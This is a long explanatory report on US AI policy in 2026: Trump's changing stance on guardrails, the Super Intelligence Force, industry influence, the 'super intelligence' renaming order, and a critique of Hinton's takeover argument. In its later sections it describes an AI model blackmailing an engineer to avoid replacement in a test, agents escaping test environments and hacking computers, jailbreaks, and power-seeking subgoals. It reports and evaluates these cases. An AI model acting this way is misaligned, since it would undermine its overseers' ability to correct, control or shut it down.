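Trump also overstated his powers when he called himself a sufficient guardrail. His June order gave the government no authority to hold back a model. He can summon executives and threaten them, as Hinton has complained he does, and that could work on a company that fears him. But it would work only if Trump accepted that there was a danger, and he called the danger a hoax on the same day he made the claim.

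### Changes and contradictions

Trump's approach to AI changed in 2026. He went from abolishing a reporting duty to inviting early tests, and then to an accord that lists alignment as something to monitor and says it may make sense "over time" to write its steps into law. In September he spoke of things that would not happen, but by November he was speaking of "bad elements". The White House had called the September meeting to address Americans' fears about AI, five weeks before an election, and the polls can explain his new tone at least as well as a change of mind can.

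Trump has contradicted himself most plainly on "guardrails". He said on 13 September that the government could put some in place, rejected calls for them on the 29th, and did not mind them in November. On 29 September, within hours of rejecting them, he also signed a document that leaves room for laws. Calling a takeover a hoax and then agreeing to monitor models for unintended hacking is less contradictory, because someone can reasonably believe that AI will break into computers but never end humanity.

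Trump's language has changed, but his position has been fairly stable. He accepts safety measures that companies adopt voluntarily, provided they do not slow the race with China, and he opposes binding rules on developers. The repeal, the Action Plan, the June order and the accord all fit this position. So does the December 2025 order, which used federal power forcefully, but against states that were making rules. His November statements are also consistent with it if the guardrails he does not mind are unenforced. Someone who understood AI well could hold the same position if they cared more about losing to China than about an AI takeover.

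The October directive fits less well because it tells companies what they must do. Whether they could safely ignore it depends on legal powers that the president's support alone does not give a task force.

### The case that Trump understands what matters

Trump's supporters can argue that to govern AI, a president needs to know what is at stake for the country and what he can get done, not how the technology works. On this view, Trump saw early that AI would shape economic growth and military power, and that US rules would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Johnson, who accepts that AI needs "some guardrails", also called losing the American edge to China "a national security threat".

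They can also point out that in September, while senators were struggling to agree on a joint bill, Trump got six competitors to sign a common set of safety practices in an afternoon. Amodei, whom much of Trump's movement detests, sat at the same table as Musk and Huang. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, wrote that thanks to Trump's leadership the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang argued that safety and speed do not conflict, because "safety is how trust is earned". If he is right, companies have commercial reasons to be careful, and the president was sensible to rely on them. Voluntary standards are also easier to revise than a statute, which helps when the technology changes every few months.

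Sacks also made a sharper argument. When the executives asked for a slowdown, he replied that they were setting the pace and could simply agree not to build superintelligence if they did not want to. This has some force as a charge of hypocrisy, since nobody was making Anthropic or OpenAI train larger models, but it is weaker as policy. A joint slowdown might need the antitrust exemption that Amodei had raised, which only a government can grant. Any firm that refused to join could also carry on unless a government stopped it.

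The supporters argue convincingly that Trump grasped the economic and strategic importance of AI, has held to a recognisable policy, and can bring rivals together. They are less convincing about the danger. They do not explain why he thought the warnings were a fraud, or why he misdescribed his own agreement on the day he signed it. Huang's argument works only for risks that customers can see in time to take their business elsewhere. Hinton fears an AI that gives no such warning, or gives it too late for people to switch the system off.

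## Who advises Trump on AI, and what can the new czar do?

Trump hears about AI from officials who disagree with one another, from investors, and from the heads of the companies he might regulate. Some of these people know a lot about the technology, and a few have pushed for more oversight. Many also have money in AI, and hardly any have worked on the problem that worries Hinton most, an AI that people cannot switch off.

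### Clayton's appointment

Trump said over the weekend of 19 September that he would appoint an AI czar. Ten days later, on the day of the accord with the six companies, he told Axios that Clayton would be good at the job, according to Curi (2026), in *Trump floats Jay Clayton as AI czar*. He made it official on Sunday 4 October, in a Truth Social post that gave the Super Intelligence Force four leaders. Clayton is the chair and remains director of national intelligence, as Yildirim (2026) reports in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. The vice chairs are:

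- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which is roughly the federal government's HR department

Other members reportedly include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists David Sacks, the previous AI czar. Accounts differ on whether Condoleezza Rice, secretary of state under George W. Bush, is a member or an outside adviser. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026).

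In his post, Trump told the task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to work out what the federal government is responsible for. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that it would look at how far existing law reaches and what Congress should do. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) highlighted another aim from that interview, preventing overregulation that stifles innovation, which prejudges part of the inquiry.

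Clayton shares Trump's view of the race with China. He told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", because being first would help the United States deal with dangers from its adversaries. This argument is reasonable for hostile governments using AI, but weaker for an AI that escapes its developers' control, because the leading country would probably face that problem first. A lead would help there only if the country used some of the extra time to work on safety.

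### The four leaders

Clayton studied engineering at the University of Pennsylvania and economics at Cambridge, then returned to Pennsylvania for a law degree, according to Kozlov (2026) in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. He spent most of his career at Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York law firm. In Trump's first term he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, and he later became the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. Trump nominated him as intelligence director in June 2026 after Tulsi Gabbard stepped down, according to Bussey's *Trump nominates Jay Clayton, former SEC chairman, current US Attorney* (2026). He took office on 3 August, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026), and had been in the job for two months when Trump gave him responsibility for AI as well.

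Clayton's work on cryptocurrency is probably the closest he has come to regulating AI. In 2017 start-ups began selling digital tokens to the public in large numbers, and Congress had passed no law about them. Under Clayton, the SEC decided that most of these sales came under the securities laws of the 1930s, and it sued sellers who had not registered.

Kupor, who has a law degree from Stanford, knows the technology business from the investor's side. He was the first employee of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, and helped run it until he joined the government in 2025. At the personnel office he launched the US Tech Force, a program that aims to place about a thousand engineers and other specialists in federal agencies for two years.

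Michael, another Stanford law graduate, was Uber's chief business officer until 2017. He has overseen the Pentagon's AI work since 2025 and led its negotiations with Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. During the dispute, Michael publicly called Amodei a liar.

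Ferguson clerked for Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas and was then Virginia's solicitor general before he joined the FTC in 2024. In September 2025 his agency ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions, an issue close to one of Hinton's concerns. He has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, over agents that escaped their test environments. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that this means he is investigating two of the companies the task force is supposed to work with.

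All four leaders trained as lawyers, and none has built AI systems or done research on them. Lawyers can advise a president on what the government may legally do, but these four will have to rely on other people to tell them whether a particular model is dangerous.

The choice of offices makes some sense, because three of the four leaders run, or help run, organisations that already had AI work to do. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a memorandum Trump signed on 5 June that gave the intelligence director, the personnel office and the Pentagon AI tasks with deadlines. But the memorandum prioritised getting AI into use quickly, and it replaced a Biden policy that had put governance first. Clayton's new role is also much wider than his intelligence post. It puts him in charge of broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to DiMolfetta's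 *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026).

### What the Force can order a company to do

The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority and no budget, Stan reports. It rests on the president's general power to organise his officials, who bring their own staff and legal powers. The task force can get federal agencies to act if Trump agrees and the law already allows it. It cannot make a company hand over a model for testing, postpone a release or pay a fine.

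Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing by AI companies, according to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). Both can seriously harm a company, but neither has powers designed for this problem. The FTC can demand documents and sue a company that misleads its customers, such as by breaking a public promise about safety, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. The Justice Department can prosecute hacking, but the main federal hacking law requires intent, and a company whose agent broke into a computer unprompted can argue that it did not intend the break-in.

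The October directive on rogue behaviour carries no penalty of its own, but a company would be unwise to ignore it because the FTC chairman is one of the officials behind it.

Kupor and some of his colleagues think this kind of pressure can be enough. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that they believe the accord's outside audits and reports to company boards carry consequences under securities law that rival those of traditional oversight. The idea is that an auditor's warning leaves a record. If a company then assures investors that its models are under control, it risks a fraud case, and shareholders may sue directors who did nothing about the warning.

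Clayton, as a former head of the SEC, should know how to use that threat. But securities law protects investors, so it offers little to a hospital whose computers a model has broken into. A company may also be able to release a dangerous product legally if it tells investors about the danger.

Trump could give the task force more information by requiring companies to report to the government. Biden's order did this under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Trump could use the same law without asking Congress.

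### The Force's work up to December

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started the 120 days, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Its report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. The leaders divided the work as follows, according to Reuters:

| Leader | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Clayton, with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross | Putting the accord into practice |
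| Michael | Reporting and response |
| Kupor | Critical infrastructure |
| Ferguson | Law enforcement and responsibility |

Michael's committee may prove the most useful. It is designing a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. In the summer, the public learned about some of the break-ins from the press. A reporting system would at least let officials compare incidents and notice patterns. But companies will be reporting to Michael, who has called one of their chief executives a liar, while a colleague of his investigates similar incidents. Without a legal duty to report, or some protection for those who do, a cautious company lawyer might advise saying as little as possible.

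The task force also asked for a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts. The first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites. Kupor had given a reason in his interview with Curi, arguing that rigid legislation might be obsolete almost at once. That is a fair objection to a law that fixes today's technical details, but a weaker one if the law leaves those details to an agency, as aviation law does.

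The accord's deadlines are the most concrete result so far, because outsiders can now see whether a company has missed one.

### David Sacks, the first AI czar

Trump named David Sacks his AI and crypto czar in December 2024. Sacks studied economics and law, was an early executive at PayPal and founded the software company Yammer before becoming a venture capitalist and popular podcaster. He had also raised money for Trump's campaign.

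Sacks thinks exaggerated fears of AI lead to rules that protect big companies from smaller rivals. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening politicians into writing rules that suited it. He also argued for selling American chips abroad so that other countries would depend on American technology.

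Sacks had a lot of influence. He was one of the three official sponsors of the July 2025 Action Plan and a leading advocate of the December order against state AI laws. He did this with an informal title that carried no more legal power than Clayton's. But Sacks mostly wanted to remove rules or stop others from making them, and a president can do much of that by instructing his own officials. Clayton could do the same with the powers he has. To restrain a company, he would need a new law or the help of an agency with suitable legal authority.

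Sacks left the post in March 2026 because he had used up his days as a special government employee, a status that lets people keep their private jobs but normally limits them to 130 days of government work in a year. He then became a co-chair of PCAST. In October, Clayton said that Sacks would lead the government's study of AI risk, according to Reuters. Sacks has spent much of the past two years arguing that other people exaggerate that risk. He may still produce a good study, but anyone who already suspected that Trump gets one-sided advice will find it hard to trust.

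### Technical expertise

The government employs people who can evaluate AI models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, founded under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, tests models with their developers' agreement. Curi reports that the department's voluntary reviews have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Clayton can also call on the National Security Agency, which has some of the government's best hackers. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, studied politics and worked at an AI data company before he became Trump's science adviser.

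It is less clear how much these specialists shape decisions. The head of the testing centre is not one of the task force's four leaders. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* cites reporting that the National Security Council's cyber staff were not central to drafting the June order on AI and security. Some senior politicians have taken a direct interest. In April, shortly before Anthropic released its Mythos model, Vance and Bessent questioned the heads of major AI and technology companies about the security of their models.

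PCAST could bring in outside scientists, but its first members came mostly from business. Hoodline's *Trump hands Silicon Valley heavyweights the keys to White House tech council* (2026) lists the 13 people Trump appointed in March. Eight of them run, founded or invest in companies that make AI or supply the computers it runs on, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sergey Brin of Google and Larry Ellison of Oracle. Another is Marc Andreessen, whose firm employed Kupor for about 16 years. The clearest example of a research scientist is John Martinis, a physicist who won a Nobel Prize for work on quantum circuits. None of the 13 is known for research on controlling AI. The council was due to grow to 24 members, according to *Trump recruits tech titans for AI advisory council*, so later appointments could have changed the balance.

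Huang and Brin understand computing far better than almost anyone in Congress, and a panel without industry experts would struggle to find out what the newest models can do. The task force has asked the council about cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The last topic comes close to the danger Hinton describes. An honest answer might be that some companies should slow down, but several council members would lose a great deal of money if the government agreed.

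### Does the industry steer Trump?

The technology lobby, which Hinton blames for Trump's opposition to regulation, has access to the president. In September 2025 Trump hosted a White House dinner for Zuckerberg, Altman and other technology executives. A year later he signed an accord whose principles the executives had drafted, according to Zuckerberg. The June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register (2026), makes it national policy to promote AI by "working collaboratively with the private sector".

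The industry has also given Trump a lot of money. Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect him in 2024. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million to the pro-Trump group MAGA Inc. in 2025. Meta and Amazon each gave $1 million to his inauguration, as did Altman personally. Andreessen has donated to pro-Trump groups, and Meta, Google and Huang helped pay for the new White House ballroom, according to *America's tech titans join White House science council to shape AI strategy* (2026). Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, but that covers all the subjects it lobbies on, including privacy and competition law.

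The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks still had stakes in 449 companies with ties to AI. He had sold some holdings, and the White House had given him waivers from the conflict-of-interest rules. Sacks denied using the job to enrich himself.

Donations and dinners show that executives can reach the president, but not that they changed his mind. Trump disliked regulation long before these donors took an interest in him, and they may have supported him for that reason. The reversal on chip exports is better evidence of influence because the order of events is known. In April 2025 the administration restricted sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip, which cost the company billions of dollars. Huang campaigned against the restriction and met Trump in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government would allow the sales. Huang's lobbying probably contributed to that decision.

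Trump has also gone against the industry. In September 2025 he put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign engineers. In 2026 he ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products during its dispute with the Pentagon. When Amodei, Altman and Musk came out in favour of a slowdown that September, Trump treated the idea as part of a conspiracy, which he would have been unlikely to do if the frontier developers controlled him.

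Huang and Zuckerberg opposed the slowdown, so Trump still had part of the industry on his side. "The tech lobby" is too broad a term for what happened in 2026, because the companies disagreed about the most important question, whether to slow down. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies that wanted to keep going persuaded Trump or he already agreed with them.

### Would a different adviser change anything?

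Before Trump had settled on Clayton, Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*, saw the promise of a czar as an attempt to smooth over the industry's recent bad publicity. Gold found little reason to think that a new adviser would change the safety debate. The administration's usual defence was that the companies could police themselves, and a czar who disagreed would have to persuade Trump first. Kupor's remarks to Curi in October support this. He said there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" and that "we need to win".

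Curi describes rival camps within the administration. Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews at the Commerce Department, while Sacks and Michael worry that new rules or a slowdown would reduce competition among frontier companies. Trump therefore gets some cautious advice, including from his chief of staff, to whom the task force reports. A chair whom both sides trust could make a difference, because he can decide which disagreements reach the president and in what form.

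Clayton might be that person. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that two weeks into his work, people in Washington gave him mostly positive reviews, and that his task force is concentrating on what it can do with current law. That focus is the best argument for having a lawyer and former regulator in the post, because Congress had passed no AI safety law by the autumn, and someone who has already applied old statutes to a new industry knows how much they can do. He has also run an agency that sued powerful companies, which few of Trump's other advisers on AI have done.

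At the SEC, though, a statute let Clayton demand registration before a sale and sue sellers who refused. He has no such power over AI, and his experience cannot make up for that. Experts also still disagree about how to show that an AI model is safe, whereas at the SEC he knew what a security was. He can hire or borrow people to advise him on safety, some of whom already work for the government. So far, however, the task force has requested its main study of the risk from a council led by Sacks and full of technology executives.

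## Is "super intelligence" another name for AI?

"Super intelligence" has been an official US government name for AI since 29 September 2026. Specialists use "superintelligence" for something much narrower, which nobody is known to have built. This mismatch is the only specific evidence Hinton is known to have offered for his claim that Trump does not understand AI. According to CFi.CN, Hinton argued that the technical term is at least 20 years old and means an intelligence that surpasses humans in every respect, so Trump's use of it proves that he knows "almost nothing" about AI.

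### The older meaning

The idea is much older than 20 years. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined it as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

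Good's argument depends on his definition being broad, because a machine that beats everyone at chess but cannot design machines would never start the process.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the modern definition of superintelligence in a 1998 paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He left open what it would be made of and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not single intellects and are bad at some things that one person does easily, such as holding a conversation. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", and points out that a chess program does not qualify.

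Hinton is therefore right that the word had an established meaning, though its boundary is vague. The phrases "practically every field" and "virtually all domains" leave unclear how many weaknesses a superintelligence may have, and researchers have no agreed test for superintelligence.

The industry had also begun to use the word more loosely before Trump adopted it. In 2025 Microsoft described a system for diagnosing illness as a step towards "medical superintelligence", which Bostrom's definition excludes because medicine is only one field. Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that frontier developers still define the word in several ways, though it typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

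### Three systems in one hospital

Suppose an unfamiliar lung infection is spreading through a hospital. A narrow AI system trained on chest X-rays might spot signs of pneumonia as well as a radiologist, but it could do nothing else. A general chatbot could suggest possible causes, summarise the research and draft a notice to staff. It would do some of this very well and some badly, so a doctor would have to check its work. A superintelligence would trace the infection better than the best epidemiologist, design a drug better than the best chemist, and persuade officials to pay for the drug better than the hospital's director.

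The best models of late 2026 are general systems with very uneven abilities. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they find software flaws faster than people can fix them. Yet they still misread pictures that most people would understand at a glance. They can also lack ordinary judgement, as when an Anthropic model submitted visa applications to the State Department during a test. They do not meet Bostrom's definition because ordinary people still outperform them in some fields, even though they surpass the best humans in others. Calling them "super" is still less of an exaggeration than it would have been for the chatbots of 2022.

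### The order of 29 September

Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on the same day as the accord with the six companies. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term in official documents and communications. Agencies must use the new name or "SI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy papers, as far as the law allows. They do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants.

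The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" in pursuit of objectives that people have set. Trump's order of January 2025, printed in the Federal Register (2025), used the same clause of the same statute to define "artificial intelligence". All three systems in the hospital would count as Super Intelligence, and so would a spam filter or software that recommends films.

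The order's preamble, which Giella quotes at length, bases the change on what "today's frontier systems" can do. That might justify a new name for frontier systems, but it doesn't justify using the same name for spam filters.

Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition of Super Intelligence for Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, notes that Kratsios was also to consider whether the new definition should replace the existing definition of AI in the statute.

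Trump went further in a Truth Social post on 8 October, calling people who keep using the old name "the enemy", Giella reports. The post has no legal force, and the order binds only the executive branch. A company that sells to the government or fears a federal investigation might still think it wise to change its vocabulary.

It is harder to tell how many companies have done so. The clearest case is the accord itself, which has "Super Intelligence" in its title and which leaders of all six companies signed with the president. This shows they were willing to accept his term there, but it is little evidence of the language they use elsewhere. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Zuckerberg's company, Meta, has since warned that people could hardly keep control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", so he was evidently not using the word for AI in general.

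### Trump's own reasons

Trump first argued for the name at the United Nations, about a week before he signed the order. He said that the word "artificial" makes intelligence fake, and objected, "It's not fake. It's actually amazing" (Schwartz, 2026, *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*). He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc, who found no other consultation mentioned in the order.

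"Artificial" can mean fake, as in artificial flowers, or made by people, as in artificial light, which is real light. The computer scientist John McCarthy used the word in the second sense in 1955, when he and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop on "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order makes a better objection, that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. McCarthy's proposal did describe making machines simulate intelligence, and many current systems solve problems in ways no person would.

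Trump's supporters could add that "artificial intelligence" was partly branding too. McCarthy later said he chose it partly to keep his work separate from cybernetics, an established field with similar interests. But unlike Trump's "super intelligence", McCarthy's phrase did not already have a different technical meaning.

Trump returned to the subject on 4 December, saying "It's not artificial, it's super" and calling the new name "a much more accurate term". He also said "sometimes it might be too super" and "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

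### Ignorance or branding?

Hinton is right that "super intelligence" had a technical meaning and that Trump uses it for all AI, but it is hard to infer from this that Trump doesn't understand AI. Amodei has spent years writing about AI that surpasses humans, yet he signed an accord that uses the term as Trump does. Nobody would conclude that Amodei knows almost nothing about AI. He may have been humouring the president, but that reason for using the term would also be unrelated to how much he knows.

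A lot of evidence suggests that the new name is branding. Trump has renamed the Gulf of Mexico, Lake Ontario and the Department of Defense, and his complaint at the UN was about how "artificial" sounds. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), called the order an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". NPR also says he is trying to reframe concerns about AI. With an election five weeks away, a president who wanted voters to feel better about an unpopular technology had an obvious motive to give it a more flattering name.

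It was an odd brand, though. Critics had used "superintelligence" for years for the machine they feared most, and Sanders had announced a bill to ban it only a few weeks earlier. An adviser who knew this and wanted to reassure the public should have warned Trump against the word.

A more cynical explanation is that Trump wanted his critics' calls for a ban on superintelligence to sound like calls for a ban on all AI. The renaming may well have that effect, but no published evidence shows that he intended it. The online vote is evidence against this explanation, because the plan would have worked only with "super" and he let followers choose "superior" instead.

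The vote is probably the best evidence of what Trump was thinking. He treated "super" and "superior" as interchangeable compliments, which suggests that he either did not know the technical meaning or did not care about it. If his followers had preferred "superior intelligence", Trump would know just as much about AI, but Hinton could not have used the word as evidence against him. Trump's claim in December that "super" is more accurate fits ignorance of the technical meaning somewhat better, but someone who knew the meaning might also say that to promote the name.

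Branding therefore explains the renaming better than ignorance does, though Trump may have been selling AI under a name whose history he did not know. Not knowing the history of one term does not show that someone knows "almost nothing" about AI. The gap is more serious, however, because this term names the main subject of Hinton's warnings. Someone who hears "superintelligence" as praise for ChatGPT will have trouble following an argument about a machine that people may be unable to control. Trump's remark about being "too super" suggests that he does connect greater ability with danger, but he did not explain what the danger was.

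### What happens to laws about superintelligence?

The order has changed very little in law so far. According to the law firm Wiley in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), federal law will cover the same technologies as before unless Congress amends the statutes. Wiley expects agencies to use the new term in guidance and procurement documents, which could then diverge from state laws and international standards.

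Companies now have to work with both terms, "AI" and "super intelligence" (SI). Dickey, a lawyer, points out in *AI by any other name?*, published the day after the order, that the terms may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in every legal context. Suppose a hospital has promised its insurer to report every AI system it uses, and then gets a federal form asking about SI. Today it can give the same list to both. If Congress later adopted a different definition of SI, the two lists might no longer match, and the hospital would need a lawyer to explain the difference.

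California's governor, the Democrat Gavin Newsom, signed an order on 30 September under which state agencies will keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative, guaranteed in early December that Congress would not use "SI" for artificial intelligence from 2027. He made an exception for the most advanced language models, provided they reach or nearly reach what he called "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu was trying to keep the term's narrower meaning, since a term that covers all AI cannot distinguish the systems that reach that bar.

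A bill like Sanders's can avoid the problem by defining superintelligence, and courts would normally apply that definition whatever the White House calls AI. The renaming matters more in public debate, where few people read definitions. The government's website now advertises a Presidential SI Challenge for schoolchildren. A parent who has seen it and then hears a senator call for a ban on superintelligence could reasonably think the senator wants to shut down a school competition. Pollsters who ask about "superintelligence" will have to explain the word first to know what respondents support or oppose.

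The new name can also make an ordinary policy sound radical. The 2025 Action Plan opened by describing a race for global dominance in artificial intelligence. On the government page *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, the race is now for "global dominance in super intelligence". A newer site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says the country is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win it. Officials may only mean that they want to lead in AI. But the day after the order, Kokotajlo told senators that Anthropic and OpenAI were actually racing towards superintelligence, and a reader cannot tell from the website whether the government is now doing the same.

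Even the agencies have not switched terms consistently. Giella found that the State Department describes a project on AI supply chains as its main effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times further down the page. The slips do no harm, because everyone knows what "AI" means. Officials will have more difficulty discussing superintelligence itself, for instance in the Super Intelligence Force's report on risk. Specialists sometimes call it "artificial superintelligence", but Trump has told agencies to stop using "artificial" and already uses "superintelligence" for AI in general.

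## How strong is Hinton's case that AI could escape human control?

Hinton thinks AI systems may become more intelligent than people and then permanently take control from them. If Hinton is wrong, Trump's dismissal of the danger is not evidence of ignorance, because Trump would have reached the right conclusion, whatever his reasons.

Hinton has made his case piece by piece in interviews. The fullest version is a conversation he had in July 2025 with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of the Atlantic, at a conference in Geneva. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) has the transcript. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

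1. Digital copies of an AI can share what they learn, so AI may become much more intelligent than people.
2. A system with a goal will acquire subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining control.
3. Less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones.
4. A takeover would leave people no second try.

### Copies that share what they learn

Suppose a developer makes a thousand identical copies of a neural network and gives each copy a different set of a thousand books. Each copy calculates how its connection strengths should change based on its books, which produces a long list of numbers called a gradient. The developer averages the gradients and applies the average to every copy, so each one has learned something from a million books. A thousand people cannot do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so they have to tell each other what they read.

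Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information, while networks with a trillion connections can share trillions of bits each time they average their gradients. He concludes that digital systems "might just be a better form of intelligence" and may realise they do not need people.

The first half of this is uncontroversial, since developers routinely train large models in roughly this way. The comparison of bits exaggerates the advantage, though, because most of the numbers in a gradient are tiny, overlapping adjustments and do not amount to a trillion separate facts. Copies also share gradients only while a developer is training them. Once in use, they normally exchange text, as people do, but much faster. Learning quickly also does not by itself give a system the goal of taking control.

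Hinton also expects AI to overtake people because he thinks it could learn without new data. At a conference in New York in May 2026, he said a model could compare its own beliefs, notice a contradiction and learn from it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). He compared this to AlphaGo, a program that first imitated expert Go players and then far surpassed them by playing against itself. The method works best where a computer can check the result, as in games and mathematics. It is harder to use in politics or biology, where a system must wait to see how people or cells respond. A takeover would also depend on skills in such fields, so AI's progress in mathematics is only partial evidence that it could manage one.

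### Goals and subgoals

An AI agent has to be able to split a task into subgoals. In Hinton's example, a traveller who wants to go from Switzerland to North America has the subgoal of getting to an airport. He argues that some subgoals help with almost any task. An agent with more power can usually achieve more, and a switched-off agent achieves nothing. An agent might therefore try to gain power and stay in operation even without a survival instinct, because it worked out that this would help.

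Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple example, an agent can enter either a room with one possible outcome or a corridor leading to three others. If its goal is equally likely to be any of the four outcomes, it will choose the corridor three times out of four. Being switched off is like entering the room, because it rules out every other outcome. The theorem applies to agents that always choose perfectly and whose goals are, in effect, random. Real models choose imperfectly, and developers try hard to give them particular goals, including accepting correction.

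Hinton's favourite evidence is a model that "decided" to blackmail an engineer who was going to turn it off, although nobody had trained it to do that. Anthropic, which reported this behaviour in May 2025, had invented the engineer and built the scenario so that the model had few other ways to avoid being replaced. The test shows that a model can work out that blackmail would keep it running and then attempt it. It is poor evidence of how often a model would do so in ordinary use, and the model may partly have been imitating stories about AI in its training data.

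Hinton rejects the crudest version of the danger. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes an example he gave in September 2026, in which an AI is told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He said a moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, but a "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world.

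A system can know what people want without giving it priority, just as a tobacco company knows that its customers would like to live longer. Hinton says that the main concern of today's systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them" and not human well-being. His reasoning about subgoals is most open to challenge here, because developers do train models to weigh other things besides the task. The dispute is about how well that training holds up in situations it did not cover.

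Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, objects to Hinton's habit of calling these systems "beings". He says they are "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of real beings. Lichtenberg thinks Hinton's warning would lose much of its urgency if Marcus were right. That seems mistaken, because an agent that breaks into a company's computers does the same damage even if it experiences nothing, as Marcus may well be right to believe.

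### Can people control something smarter than themselves?

Hinton often asks for examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. The only one he usually offers is a baby controlling its mother, which he says was hard for evolution to produce. Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024) reports that he has compared people beside future AI to three-year-olds. ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026) reports that he said in Tenerife in October 2026 that people will not understand some of what AI tells them, just as rats do not understand prime numbers. He therefore expects attempts to keep people "dominant" over smarter machines to fail, as he said at a Las Vegas conference covered in Digital Watch's *Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could destroy humanity*.

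Among people, however, the less intelligent often control the more intelligent. Generals command physicists, and shareholders dismiss engineers whose work they do not understand. Laws, money and strength in numbers let them do so. Hinton could correctly reply that the gap between a general and a physicist is tiny compared with the gap between a person and a rat. But developers have means of controlling AI that rats never had over people. They design the model, choose what it learns, test copies of it thousands of times and own the computers it runs on. They can also look inside it, although they understand only part of what they find.

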